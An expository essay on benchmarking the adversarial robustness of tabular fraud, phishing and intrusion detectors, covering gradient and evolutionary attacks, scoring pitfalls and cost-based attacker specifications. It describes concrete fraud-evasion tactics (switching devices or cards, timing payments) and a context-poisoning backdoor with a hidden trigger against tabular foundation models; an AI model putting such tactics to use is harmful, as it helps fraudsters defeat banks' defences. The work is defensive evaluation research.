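RLN's score of about 94% on botnet traffic is almost no evidence of the network's robustness, because the attack search stopped too early. According to the paper's appendix, longer searches lower robust accuracy in only four of the 20 combinations, but its figures show drops of more than one percentage point in 12 of the 20 between 100 and 1,000 rounds.

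Raising the perturbation budget doesn't reveal whether an attack has searched enough. RLN's robust accuracy on botnet traffic stayed at 94.0% when ε rose from 0.5 to 5, but fell to zero when the attack searched ten times as much at ε = 0.5.

A larger budget can't make a model harder to fool, yet on the credit data some networks scored higher with one. STG's robust accuracy rose from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9% at ε = 5, so at least ten points of the second score come from attacks that the search missed. Testers can remove this error by counting an attack that succeeds at one budget as a success at all larger budgets. They should also lengthen the search until scores stop falling, and publish the scores at each length. Even then, a flat result like STG's on botnet traffic is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

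### Why gradient attacks can't test tree models

Suppose the invented bank uses a decision tree that gives a payment a fraud score of 0.80 if the account is less than 400 days old and 0.30 otherwise. For a 365-day-old account, adding or subtracting a day doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow and leaves the record unchanged, even though the bank would accept the payment if the account were 35 days older.

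XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its output is constant almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a failed gradient attack gives no information about its robustness.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) therefore marks CAPGD as not applicable to XGBoost and random forests, and relies on the evolutionary search. It also tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two tabular foundation models pretrained on synthetic tables. To classify records from a new table, a user supplies labelled examples from that table, called the context, instead of retraining the model.

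The experiments used three TabularBench datasets, an L2 budget of 0.5 and contexts of up to 10,000 rows. Each cell gives accuracy on the attacked class without an attack, then under CAPGD, then under the full attack.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / n.a. / 27.5 | 95.9 / n.a. / 48.3 | 49.3 / n.a. / 11.0 |
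| XGBoost | 67.9 / n.a. / 10.3 | 97.4 / n.a. / 16.3 | 80.4 / n.a. / 35.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |

XGBoost has the highest accuracy on phishing before the attack and the lowest of these five models after it.

Another way to attack a tree model is to build adversarial examples against a neural network and test them on the tree model. On credit data, examples built against VIME lowered XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, about as far as the direct attack did. On phishing data, the most effective substitute network lowered it only to 46.6%, compared with 16.3% for the direct attack. A tree model that withstands examples built against another model may therefore still be vulnerable to a direct attack.

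### Foundation models and a defence that looked almost perfect

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models. The two foundation models are indeed more vulnerable than STG, but they are about as vulnerable as XGBoost, and slightly less so on phishing.

The team tried two defences. One fine-tunes the model's weights on adversarial examples. The other leaves the weights unchanged and replaces context rows with adversarial versions that keep their correct labels. They prepared each defence with either CAPGD or the full attack, using a budget of 0.3, then attacked the defended model with a budget of 0.5. The table shows accuracy in per cent for TabPFNv2 on phishing addresses.

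| Defence | Attack used to prepare it | No attack | Under CAPGD | Under the full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| Fine-tuned weights | CAPGD | 97.1 | 53.2 | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuned weights | full attack | 97.2 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Altered context | CAPGD | 95.6 | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| Altered context | full attack | 96.2 | 96.1 | 69.4 |

The context prepared with CAPGD scores 94.7% under CAPGD, almost as high as without an attack. Under the full attack it scores 25.9%, less than one point better than with no defence. Testing only with gradient attacks such as CAPGD would therefore have made the defence look almost completely effective.

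Preparing the context with the full attack gave a real improvement, to 69.4% for TabPFNv2 and 75.6% for TabICL, but the test used the same kind of attack as the preparation. A longer search might also lower the defended models' robust accuracy. Against the undefended models, extending the search from 50 to 200 rounds cut robust accuracy on phishing by more than half.

### Comparing an attack with random noise

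Even a weak attack can have a high success rate, because some models change their predictions after almost any disturbance. Random noise of the same size as the attack's changes provides a baseline. If the noise succeeds as often as the attack, choosing the direction of the changes added nothing.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, made this comparison for TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. CIC-IDS2017 has 75 usable features, and N-BaIoT, which covers internet-connected devices, has 114. They ran five trials per setting, each with 2,000 labelled rows as context (or as training data for XGBoost) and 1,000 test rows.

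Because XGBoost has no gradient, they trained a small neural network to imitate each model's output probabilities. They ran 50 gradient steps against this network, then tried the altered records on the original model. For the noise, they shifted every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε standard deviations.

The table shows the gap, which is the attack's success rate minus the noise's, in percentage points.

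| Model | CIC-IDS2017 | N-BaIoT |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 38.0 at ε = 0.20 (largest) | 54.3 at ε = 0.30 (largest) |
| TabICL | 35.1 at ε = 0.05, 0.6 at ε = 0.50 | 0.1 at ε = 0.05, 51.4 at ε = 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 38.5 at ε = 0.30 (largest) | 52.0 at ε = 0.10 (largest), 38.6 at ε = 0.50 |

On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL still succeeded often at ε = 0.50, but noise succeeded almost as often. Nassiri and colleagues interpret this as general sensitivity to disturbance. For XGBoost on N-BaIoT at the same budget, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of records and noise on 26.1%.

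The gap between the success rates of an attack and random noise measures the quality of the attack. A small gap doesn't mean that the model is safe, because a model that random noise can fool is less robust than one that only a carefully aimed attack can fool. Benchmarks should therefore report both success rates and the gap.

The comparison also favours the attack somewhat, because gradient attacks tend to push features to the limit, while noise drawn evenly between −ε and ε moves a feature by ε/2 on average. With 75 features, the noise has a typical L2 size of 5ε, compared with 8.7ε when every feature is at the limit. This difference in size may explain part of the gap. A stricter control would move every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random.

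The study's success rates don't measure how often real intrusions would succeed, because the attacker could change every feature, no rules linked the features, and any changed prediction counted as a success, even if the change made the model flag harmless traffic as an attack.

An attacker may also be able to tamper with a foundation model's context, and evasion tests don't cover this weakness. The researchers planted ten rows with a hidden trigger and a false "benign" label among the 2,000 context rows from CIC-IDS2017. TabPFN-2.5 then classified 95.9% of the malicious records carrying the trigger as benign, and TabICL 99.7%.

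### When a model flags nearly everything

TabularBench attacks only one class, so wrongly flagging legitimate addresses in the phishing test doesn't affect a model's robust accuracy. A model can therefore get a high score by flagging almost everything, as TabNet did on the intensive-care data.

The table compares several phishing detectors, using figures from separate parts of the appendix to Simonetto and colleagues' TabularBench. Precision is the share of flagged addresses that are phishing. The last column follows from the other figures and the dataset's equal split between phishing and legitimate addresses.

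| Network and training | Robust accuracy | Overall accuracy | Precision | Legitimate addresses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, ordinary with synthetic data (WGAN) | 95.2% | 61.2% | 56.4% | 77% |
| TabNet, adversarial | 91.8% | 70.0% | 62.6% | 59% |
| STG, adversarial | 90.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% | 22% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 56.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 8% |

The network in the first row has the highest robust accuracy of all 70 phishing detectors, but it flags more than three quarters of legitimate addresses as phishing. The adversarially trained TabNet beats STG by 1.8 points but raises almost three times as many false alarms.

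Six of the botnet detectors have a robust accuracy of 100%, but none of them classifies more than 1.6% of all connections correctly. They label practically all traffic, including legitimate traffic, as botnet traffic, so an attacker has no way to get a connection accepted. The benchmark's main figures leave out models whose performance collapsed, but its main table includes the TabNet with 70% accuracy.

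That TabNet ranks addresses well, giving a random phishing address a higher score than a random legitimate one 94.7% of the time. But its threshold is too low. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms and also make evasion easier, so part of the 91.8% reflects where the threshold is set.

To compare models fairly, testers can set each model's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of legitimate records, say 1%, before attacking them. A cost matrix that covers ordinary false alarms as well as attacks would also reveal a model that flags everything.

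### Precision and recall for rare classes

Overall accuracy reveals the problem on the phishing data because half of the addresses are phishing, but it is much less useful when the class of interest is rare. Only 0.74% of the botnet data is botnet traffic, so a detector that never raises an alarm is more than 99% accurate.

Two measures describe performance on the rare class:

precision = frauds flagged / all records flagged

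recall = frauds flagged / all frauds

Robust accuracy on a single attacked class is recall under attack. Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If π is the share of frauds, R the recall and F the share of legitimate records flagged, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The adversarially trained TabNet has a precision of 62.6% when half of the addresses are phishing. If one address in 100 were phishing, its precision would be 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for every phishing address it detected.

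Ranking models by robust accuracy alone can favor one that raises many false alarms, as Simonetto and colleagues' botnet results show. One RLN network, trained with synthetic records generated by CTGAN, has 98.6% overall accuracy, 95.6% robust accuracy and 33.8% precision, so about two of every three alarms are false. Another RLN network, trained adversarially on a mixture of real and recombined records, has 95.3% robust accuracy and almost perfect precision. Hardly any security team would prefer the first network, although it ranks slightly higher on robust accuracy.

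Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. Average precision, the measure in *FraudBench*, summarises all thresholds at once:

average precision = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ,

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall when the model flags only the k records with the highest scores. Suppose two of ten payments are frauds, and the detector ranks them first and fourth. Its average precision is ½ × (1/1 + 2/4) = 0.75. If an attack pushes the first fraud down to sixth place, the other fraud moves up to third, and average precision falls to ½ × (1/3 + 2/6) = 0.33.

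Average precision depends only on how a model ranks the records, so a model can't raise it by flagging everything. But a random ranking scores roughly the share of frauds, which is 0.002 on one *FraudBench* dataset and 0.2 on another, so scores are not comparable across datasets. Average precision also doesn't show how many frauds get through at the threshold the bank uses. A benchmark for rare classes should also report precision and recall at that threshold, before and after an attack that alters only the frauds.

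### AURORA's combined score

AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, combines several measures into one score from 0 to 100. It first reduces the weight of attacks that move records too far. Let D be an attack's median distance from the original records, T the threshold, and x the amount by which D exceeds T, or zero if it doesn't. The weight is

- 1 if x = 0;
- 1 − 0.9x/T if x is between 0 and T;
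- T / (20(x − T/2)) if x is greater than T.

At twice the threshold the weight is 0.1, and it keeps shrinking from there. AURORA multiplies the attack success rate and the misclassification rate by this weight, and then calculates

score = 100 − (weighted success rate + weighted misclassification rate + deterioration) / 3.

Deterioration is the percentage of the model's original accuracy that the attack removes. A score of up to 20 means "not robust", 61 to 80 means "robust", and above 80 means "very robust".

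Silva and colleagues tested CatBoost, a tree-based model, on 1,000 records of network traffic with two numeric fields and two categorical ones, protocol and connection state. They ran one set of attacks that kept categories valid and another set of attacks in their original form, which ignores the structure of tables. The original HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should hold 0 or 1.

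| Attacks | Average over all attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Valid categories | 65 (robust) | 13 (not robust) |
| Original versions | 83 (very robust) | 73 (robust) |

The same model can therefore be rated anywhere from "not robust" to "very robust", depending on the attacks and how the tool combines them. The paper presents the scores of 83 and 73 as a warning that unsuitable attacks can mislead users. The formula makes this mistake easy. HopSkipJump's original version changed 81.8% of predictions at a median distance of 147, and the discount reduced this to 0.12%. An invalid success then counts in the model's favour, much as it does when *FraudBench* filters out broken records without looking for feasible changes that flip the prediction.

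Deterioration isn't discounted, because it mixes results on clean and altered data. It accounts for nearly all of the 27 points lost in the worst-case score of 73. Even if unsuitable attacks made every prediction wrong, the two weighted terms would be close to zero and deterioration would be 100. The score would then be about 67, so attacks this far beyond the threshold can never bring a model below "robust".

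The average of 65 has a different problem because it includes an attack that can't work on this kind of model. The attack, ZOO, estimates gradients from small changes in the model's output, and it never fooled CatBoost, probably because tree models have flat outputs. The published figures average 65.8 with ZOO counted as zero successes and 54.4 without it, so including ZOO adds 11 points to the robustness score. A real attacker would use the method that works, so the worst case is the more useful score.

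### Why AURORA doesn't discount category changes

The worst-case score of 13 depends on what AURORA considers a realistic change. Its threshold, as described earlier, allows 2 for each categorical field, which is exactly what a valid switch adds to the distance. In the CatBoost test, the medians of the numeric fields added almost nothing more:

T = 2 × 2 + (0.02 to 0.07) = 4.02 to 4.07.

An attack that replaces both the protocol and the connection state has a distance of 4, which is below the threshold, so x = 0 and the weight is 1 whichever categories are involved. The constrained version of HopSkipJump had a median distance of 4.0, and its misclassification rate was 42.9% both before and after the discount.

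Changing an attack's protocol may require rebuilding the attack, and a connection's state depends partly on how the other computer responds. AURORA checks that each field holds exactly one category, but not whether an attacker could produce that combination of categories, so CatBoost may be less vulnerable to real intruders than a score of 13 suggests.

### Curves instead of single scores

A score at one budget also doesn't show how robust a model is at other budgets. Simonetto and colleagues attacked the ordinary phishing networks at four values of ε.

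| Network | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 81.4% | 58.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 69.7% | 49.5% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| RLN | 36.5% | 10.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| TabTransformer | 31.5% | 8.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 21.9% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

At the default budget of ε = 0.5, STG leads VIME by more than eight points, but the lead is gone at ε = 1. TabNet is almost ten points behind TabTransformer at ε = 0.25 and two points ahead at ε = 0.5. Defenders could reasonably choose different networks depending on how large they expect an attacker's changes to be.

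Testers can plot the same kind of curve with dollars on the horizontal axis. For each record, they look for the cheapest attack that succeeds. Robust accuracy at a budget of B dollars is the share of attacked records that the model classifies correctly and whose cheapest known attack costs more than B. The curve never rises as the budget grows, and a defender can read off the result for any attacker's budget without rerunning the test.

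The average cost of evasion is a poor substitute for the curve. Suppose it costs $50 to get any payment past one detector. With a second detector, it costs $1 for half of the payments and $99 for the other half. The average is $50 for both, but a fraudster who can spend $10 per payment gets none past the first detector and half past the second.

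## What must a realistic benchmark specify?

A realistic benchmark must describe its attacker in enough detail that two teams testing the same detector would run the same test. The table gives such a description for the invented bank, and all the prices in it are invented.

| Item | What it settles | Specification for the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | which change of predicted class the attacker wants | a fraudulent payment that the detector blocks should pass as legitimate |
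| Mutable features | what the attacker can change | amount (downwards only), account age, device type |
| Feature costs | the price of each change | lower amount $0; different device $5; brand-new account $0; 730-day account $20; 1,095-day account $24; 730-day account with iPhone logins $22 |
| Total budget | the most the attacker will spend on changing one payment | $50 |
| Gain | what a successful attack brings | the amount charged, of which the fraudster wants to keep at least $20 |
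| Domain rules | which altered records could exist | amounts in steps of $20; exactly one device; all averages and counts recalculated |
| Access | what the attacker learns about the model | main test: whether each payment goes through; upper bound: the fraud scores too |
| Queries | how often the attacker can try | main test: 50 stolen cards at $20 each, one lost with every decline; upper bound: no limit |
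| Attacks | which searches the testers run | main test: a learning attack, imitation of ordinary payments, random changes; upper bound: every permitted combination |
| Results | what the testers publish | share of frauds accepted at each budget up to $50; the attacker's total profit; precision and recall before and after, with 1% of legitimate payments flagged |
| Price ranges | how wrong the prices could be | device $2 to $10; stolen card $12 to $30; older accounts 0.6 to 1.8 times the listed price |
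| Version | which attacker a score refers to | 1.0, with the date of the price list |

The budget and the gain together limit what the fraudster spends on one payment:

c(x, x′) ≤ min($50, g(x′) − $20).

The limit is $50 for a $200 payment and drops to $40 if the fraudster lowers the amount to $60. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) models card fraud as a game and defines the fraudster's gain the same way, as the payment amount if the fraud goes undetected and nothing otherwise. In that game the bank also loses a fixed share of the amount for each false alarm, so testers could report the bank's losses in dollars.

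Because this price list is so short, testers can run the detector on every version of a payment and find the cheapest successful attack with certainty. A $200 payment has 10 possible amounts, three devices and four account ages, which makes 120 versions. Ten more fields with four options each would multiply that number by about a million, and testers would again need the search methods from the previous section.

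### What the attacker sees, and how many tries there are

A fraudster who knows the detector's scores can get the $200 payment accepted most cheaply with the $22 account with iPhone logins, which lowers the fraud score to 0.48. A fraudster who sees only whether payments go through might start with the $5 device switch. The score falls to 0.70, the bank declines the payment, and the card is lost. The second attempt, with a new card for $20 and a 730-day account for another $20, succeeds. This fraudster has spent $45 instead of $22, but now knows what works, and the next payment costs $22.

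How many tries do real systems allow? *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
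| No answer | 19.1% |

Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes too many queries, because the attacks in eight of the 11 black-box papers they compared needed between 100 and 1,000. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, since systems with higher query limits also allow those attacks. About 24% of the systems would allow an attack that needs 1,000 queries. The survey also provides little evidence about fraud detection, because fewer than 5% of respondents' companies were in finance or insurance.

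A simple query limit doesn't capture all the ways a payment system restricts attackers. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that fraudsters have few cards and get feedback late, and that automatic checks block cards used too often. The system also judges each card by its own history, so the result for one card may not apply to another.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) presents an attack built for these conditions. The paper divides the features of a payment into those the fraudster controls (such as the amount), those the fraudster knows but can't change (such as the card's details), and those the fraudster can't see (such as the bank's record of past payments). Every query is an attempted fraud, so the fraudster can't practise beforehand. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It reads the known features,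 draws values for the controllable ones from a probability distribution, submits the payment, and adjusts the distribution according to whether the payment goes through.

The experiment used simulated card payments to test the attack against a random forest and a neural network, each paired with a rule that rejects extreme values. Before the attack, the two models caught 82% and 81% of frauds. The table shows the attack's average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts.

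| What the attacker controls | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 15% / 37% / 75% | 72% / 86% / 89% |
| Only the features of the payment itself | 24% / 25% / 28% | 80% / 93% / 97% |

The second row is the realistic one, since fraudsters can't set the bank's averages at will. In that row, the random forest remained robust, while the neural network failed almost completely. Attacks that imitated ordinary payments succeeded 26% of the time against the forest and 33% against the network. These attacks need a sample of past transactions but no feedback from the detector.

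The two models differ more in the fraudster's profit than in these success rates. Suppose each accepted payment brings in $200 and the fraudster has the 50 cards in the specification. At the average rates for the first 300 attempts, the fraudster runs out of cards after about 66 attempts on the forest, with 16 payments accepted and a profit of roughly $2,200. Against the network, the cards last for 250 attempts, 200 payments are accepted, and the profit is about $39,000. Fraud is profitable even against the forest, because a fraudster with $20 cards breaks even at a success rate of only 9%.

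Outside payments, a query that the system accepts may bring the attacker nothing but information. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argues that testers should still count flagged and unflagged queries separately, because a flagged one triggers further security measures. Attacks redesigned to avoid flags cut their number to a few hundred, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) considers more than enough to alert a defender. They also needed millions of unflagged queries, and those aren't free either. In an example from *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), 100 flagged queries cost the attacker 10 new accounts, while a million unflagged ones cost about 400. A benchmark can price both:

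query cost = (flagged queries × price of a flag) + (unflagged queries × price of a query).

In that example, a flag costs 250 times as much as an ordinary query, but ordinary queries account for nearly all of the total cost.

Hiding a model's scores is a weak defence by itself. The attack by Kazoom and colleagues uses only the predicted class, and it succeeded on more than 95% of records in a credit-card approval dataset against all eight models they tried. They describe it as needing few queries and limited it to 10 iterations, but that limit doesn't give the number of queries. The search for the decision boundary and the later refinement each take several queries, and the SHAP values that guide the attack take more. The published figures don't show whether a fraudster with 50 cards could carry it out.

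Most tabular benchmarks give the attacker much more freedom. With its default settings, the evolutionary search in TabularBench can query the model about 10,000 times to change one record. That is appropriate for estimating an upper bound on the attacker's success, so the specification includes this kind of test as well as the more restricted one. A large gap between their results would mean that much of the bank's protection depends on secrecy and on blocking cards.

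### When the bank calculates the features

Fraud detectors rely heavily on features computed from payments, such as the number made with a card in the past 24 hours. A fraudster can change these features only by changing those payments. Suppose a card has already been charged $100 and $150 today, and the fraudster now tries to charge $200.

| Action (invented example) | This payment | Payments in 24 hours | Total | Average |
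|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | 3 | $450 | $150 |
| Lower the amount | $50 | 3 | $300 | $100 |
| Wait until tomorrow evening | $200 | 1 | $200 | $200 |
| Use a new card | $200 | 1 | $200 | $200 |

An attack that edits the columns directly might lower the total to $300 without changing any other column, which no set of payments could do. It might also miss the new card, because that changes three columns at once by large amounts. Charging for each column separately would overstate the cost of the new card, which is a single $20 purchase.

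Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, changed the raw payment and carried the effects through to the calculated features. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Change categories and numbers in the payment itself, keeping related fields such as latitude and longitude together.
2. Shift the time of the payment and update the features that depend on it.
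3. Change the amount and update the totals and averages.
4. If the fraudster switches cards, reset the features that describe the card's history.

Some features can be updated exactly. If a card's hourly total is $1,200 and the current payment drops from $100 to $50, the total becomes $1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder because it changes which earlier payments fall inside the window, and recalculating everything would slow the attack search too much. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large shop, Melo and colleagues looked up the average value at the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments, they trained models to predict the new value from the original payment and the length of the delay. They dropped the features these models predicted badly, which did not noticeably weaken the detector.

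They also interviewed fraud experts to set a cost for each change to the raw payment, scaled so that the costs of all the largest changes add up to 100.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details the same | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

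The order of the costs is plausible, but their scale is rough. The cost of a delay grows with the logarithm of its length in milliseconds, so the stated formula gives a one-second delay a cost of about 6, which is higher than the cost of faking a location. The team calls the values illustrative.

The data covered about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent, with about 250 calculated features. The detector, a tree-based model, caught 58% of frauds while flagging 1% of legitimate payments. Random search, with 500 tries for each fraud, got between 20% and 80% of frauds past the detector, depending on the cost limit. Changing the card was especially effective. A greedy search did better at almost every limit.

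Performance here is the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates up to 1%. Moderate attacks cut the detector's performance by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to guessing. Adversarially trained detectors held up much better under attack but performed 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments. The actions an attacker could afford mattered more than the exact size of the budget. Training with a cost limit of 65 worked about as well as training with 82, because both limits allow the same kinds of change, including a new card.

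The study shows that testers can attack raw payments at the scale of a real system. It doesn't show how much propagation changes a model's score, because the team didn't compare these attacks with attacks on the calculated features. The attacker also saw the detector's scores and had 500 tries per payment. The method alters one payment at a time, so it ignores the effect on the fraudster's next payment.

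Public benchmarks face a more basic problem because recalculating an average requires the payments behind it. Feedzai's data are private, and the best-known public card-fraud dataset contains mostly anonymous columns. Partly for this reason, Lunghi and colleagues used simulated payments, which keep the meaning of every field. But their generator simplifies by creating customers and payment terminals independently, so an attacker can't infer anything about one from the other.

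### Which conclusions survive uncertain prices?

Price estimates will be wrong, so testers should repeat the ranking with other plausible price lists. If they have stored the predictions for all 120 versions of each payment, they can do this without attacking the detectors again, by recalculating which successful version is cheapest.

Three detectors might each let a fraud through after a different set of changes. The prices of these changes come from the ranges in the specification.

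| Invented example | What gets the fraud through | All prices low | Listed prices | All prices high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | different device | $2 | $5 | $10 |
| Detector 2 | 730-day account | $12 | $20 | $36 |
| Detector 3 | different device and new card | $14 | $25 | $40 |

Detector 2 is safer than detector 1 across these price ranges, because the cheapest older account ($12) costs more than the most expensive device switch ($10). Detector 3 is safer than detector 1 whatever the prices, because to fool it the fraudster has to buy everything needed to fool detector 1, plus a new card.

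Detector 3 also beats detector 2 in every column of the table, but the ranking reverses if older accounts are expensive ($36) while devices and cards are cheap ($2 and $12). Evading detector 2 then costs $36, and evading detector 3 only $14. Multiplying every price by the same number can never change which detector costs more to evade, so the test has to vary prices relative to each other. With three uncertain prices, that means trying all eight combinations of high and low.

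Those eight combinations are enough when each detector has one weakness. When a detector has several, the cheapest one to exploit can change as prices change, so a ranking can hold at every extreme but fail somewhere in between. In that case, testers should also draw a few thousand price lists at random from within the ranges.

The bank can report that detectors 2 and 3 are both safer than detector 1, and that detector 3 is safer than detector 2 when a device switch and a card together cost more than an older account. Stating this condition is more useful than calling the second result uncertain, because the bank then knows which prices to check. The Twitter spam models of Chen and colleagues also swapped ranks when the cost weights changed.

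### What do current benchmarks specify?

The next table compares the specification with TabularBench by Simonetto and colleagues, TabAttackBench by He and colleagues, *FraudBench*, and AURORA by Silva and colleagues.

| Item | TabularBench | TabAttackBench | FraudBench | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | out of one critical class | any wrong class | any changed prediction | any changed prediction, or a chosen class |
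| Mutable features | listed for some datasets | no list | listed for three of four datasets | all fields in its published test |
| Feature costs | none | none | none | none |
| Total budget | L2 distance | L∞ distance for three attacks, none for two | L∞ distance | discount beyond a distance threshold |
| Gain | none | none | none | none |
| Domain rules | within and between fields | valid categories | within and between fields | within single fields |
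| Calculated features | only through rules between fields | no | loan instalment recalculated | no |
| Access | model internals and scores | model internals | model internals, or outputs only | mostly outputs only |
| Query limit for the attacker | none | none | none | none, but reports run time |
| Attacks | gradient, then evolutionary search | five gradient attacks and noise | one gradient attack, two black-box attacks | five, mostly black-box |
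| Main results | robust accuracy | success rate, four measures of subtlety | average precision, feasible flips | combined score, average and worst case |
| Price ranges | none | none | none | none |

The four benchmarks have made the most progress on domain rules. They all leave out feature costs, the attacker's gain and query limits, the items that depend most on the attacker's circumstances. Adding these wouldn't always require a new benchmark. TabularBench already accepts other distance measures and new datasets, so a research group could contribute a card-fraud task with a list of feature costs and reuse the existing models and attacks.

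### Is such a specification too narrow?

A detailed specification describes one kind of fraudster at one bank in one year. Its results may not carry over to loan applications or even to another bank, and the price of stolen cards may halve before the paper is published. A simple rule such as ε = 0.1 applies to any table and never goes out of date. *FraudBench* makes a milder form of this trade-off by covering only financial data, and it presents itself as an addition to TabularBench, not a replacement.

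Version numbers solve much of the problem of benchmarks becoming outdated. If the price of a device switch falls from $5 to $2, the maintainers can publish version 1.1 and rerun the stored models. Scores from version 1.0 still correctly describe robustness to an attacker who pays $5. The test payments must stay the same across versions, or nobody can tell whether new prices or new data changed a score. Scores with an L∞ budget also become outdated, because real attackers change while ε stays the same, but nothing in the benchmark shows this.

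For breadth, evaluators can also run the same models through a common stress test, with one distance budget and the same attacks on every dataset. If the stress test and the specification rank two detectors differently, the bank should follow the specification, as long as the specification's ranking holds across the price ranges.

This approach has two drawbacks. Someone has to collect prices and maintain the versions, which is duller work than designing a new attack and earns less credit. Developers can also train for exactly the published price list, which may produce a detector that resists the $5 device switch but fails against a change not on the list. The maintainers can keep a few price lists and purchasable packages private for the final test, but outsiders then can't reproduce that part of the score.

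The loss of breadth is harder to fix. Ten specifications for ten kinds of fraud would not show that one type of model is generally more robust than another, unless the same type consistently did better. Using the same perturbation budget ε for every dataset would not show this either, because the same ε means different things in different datasets.
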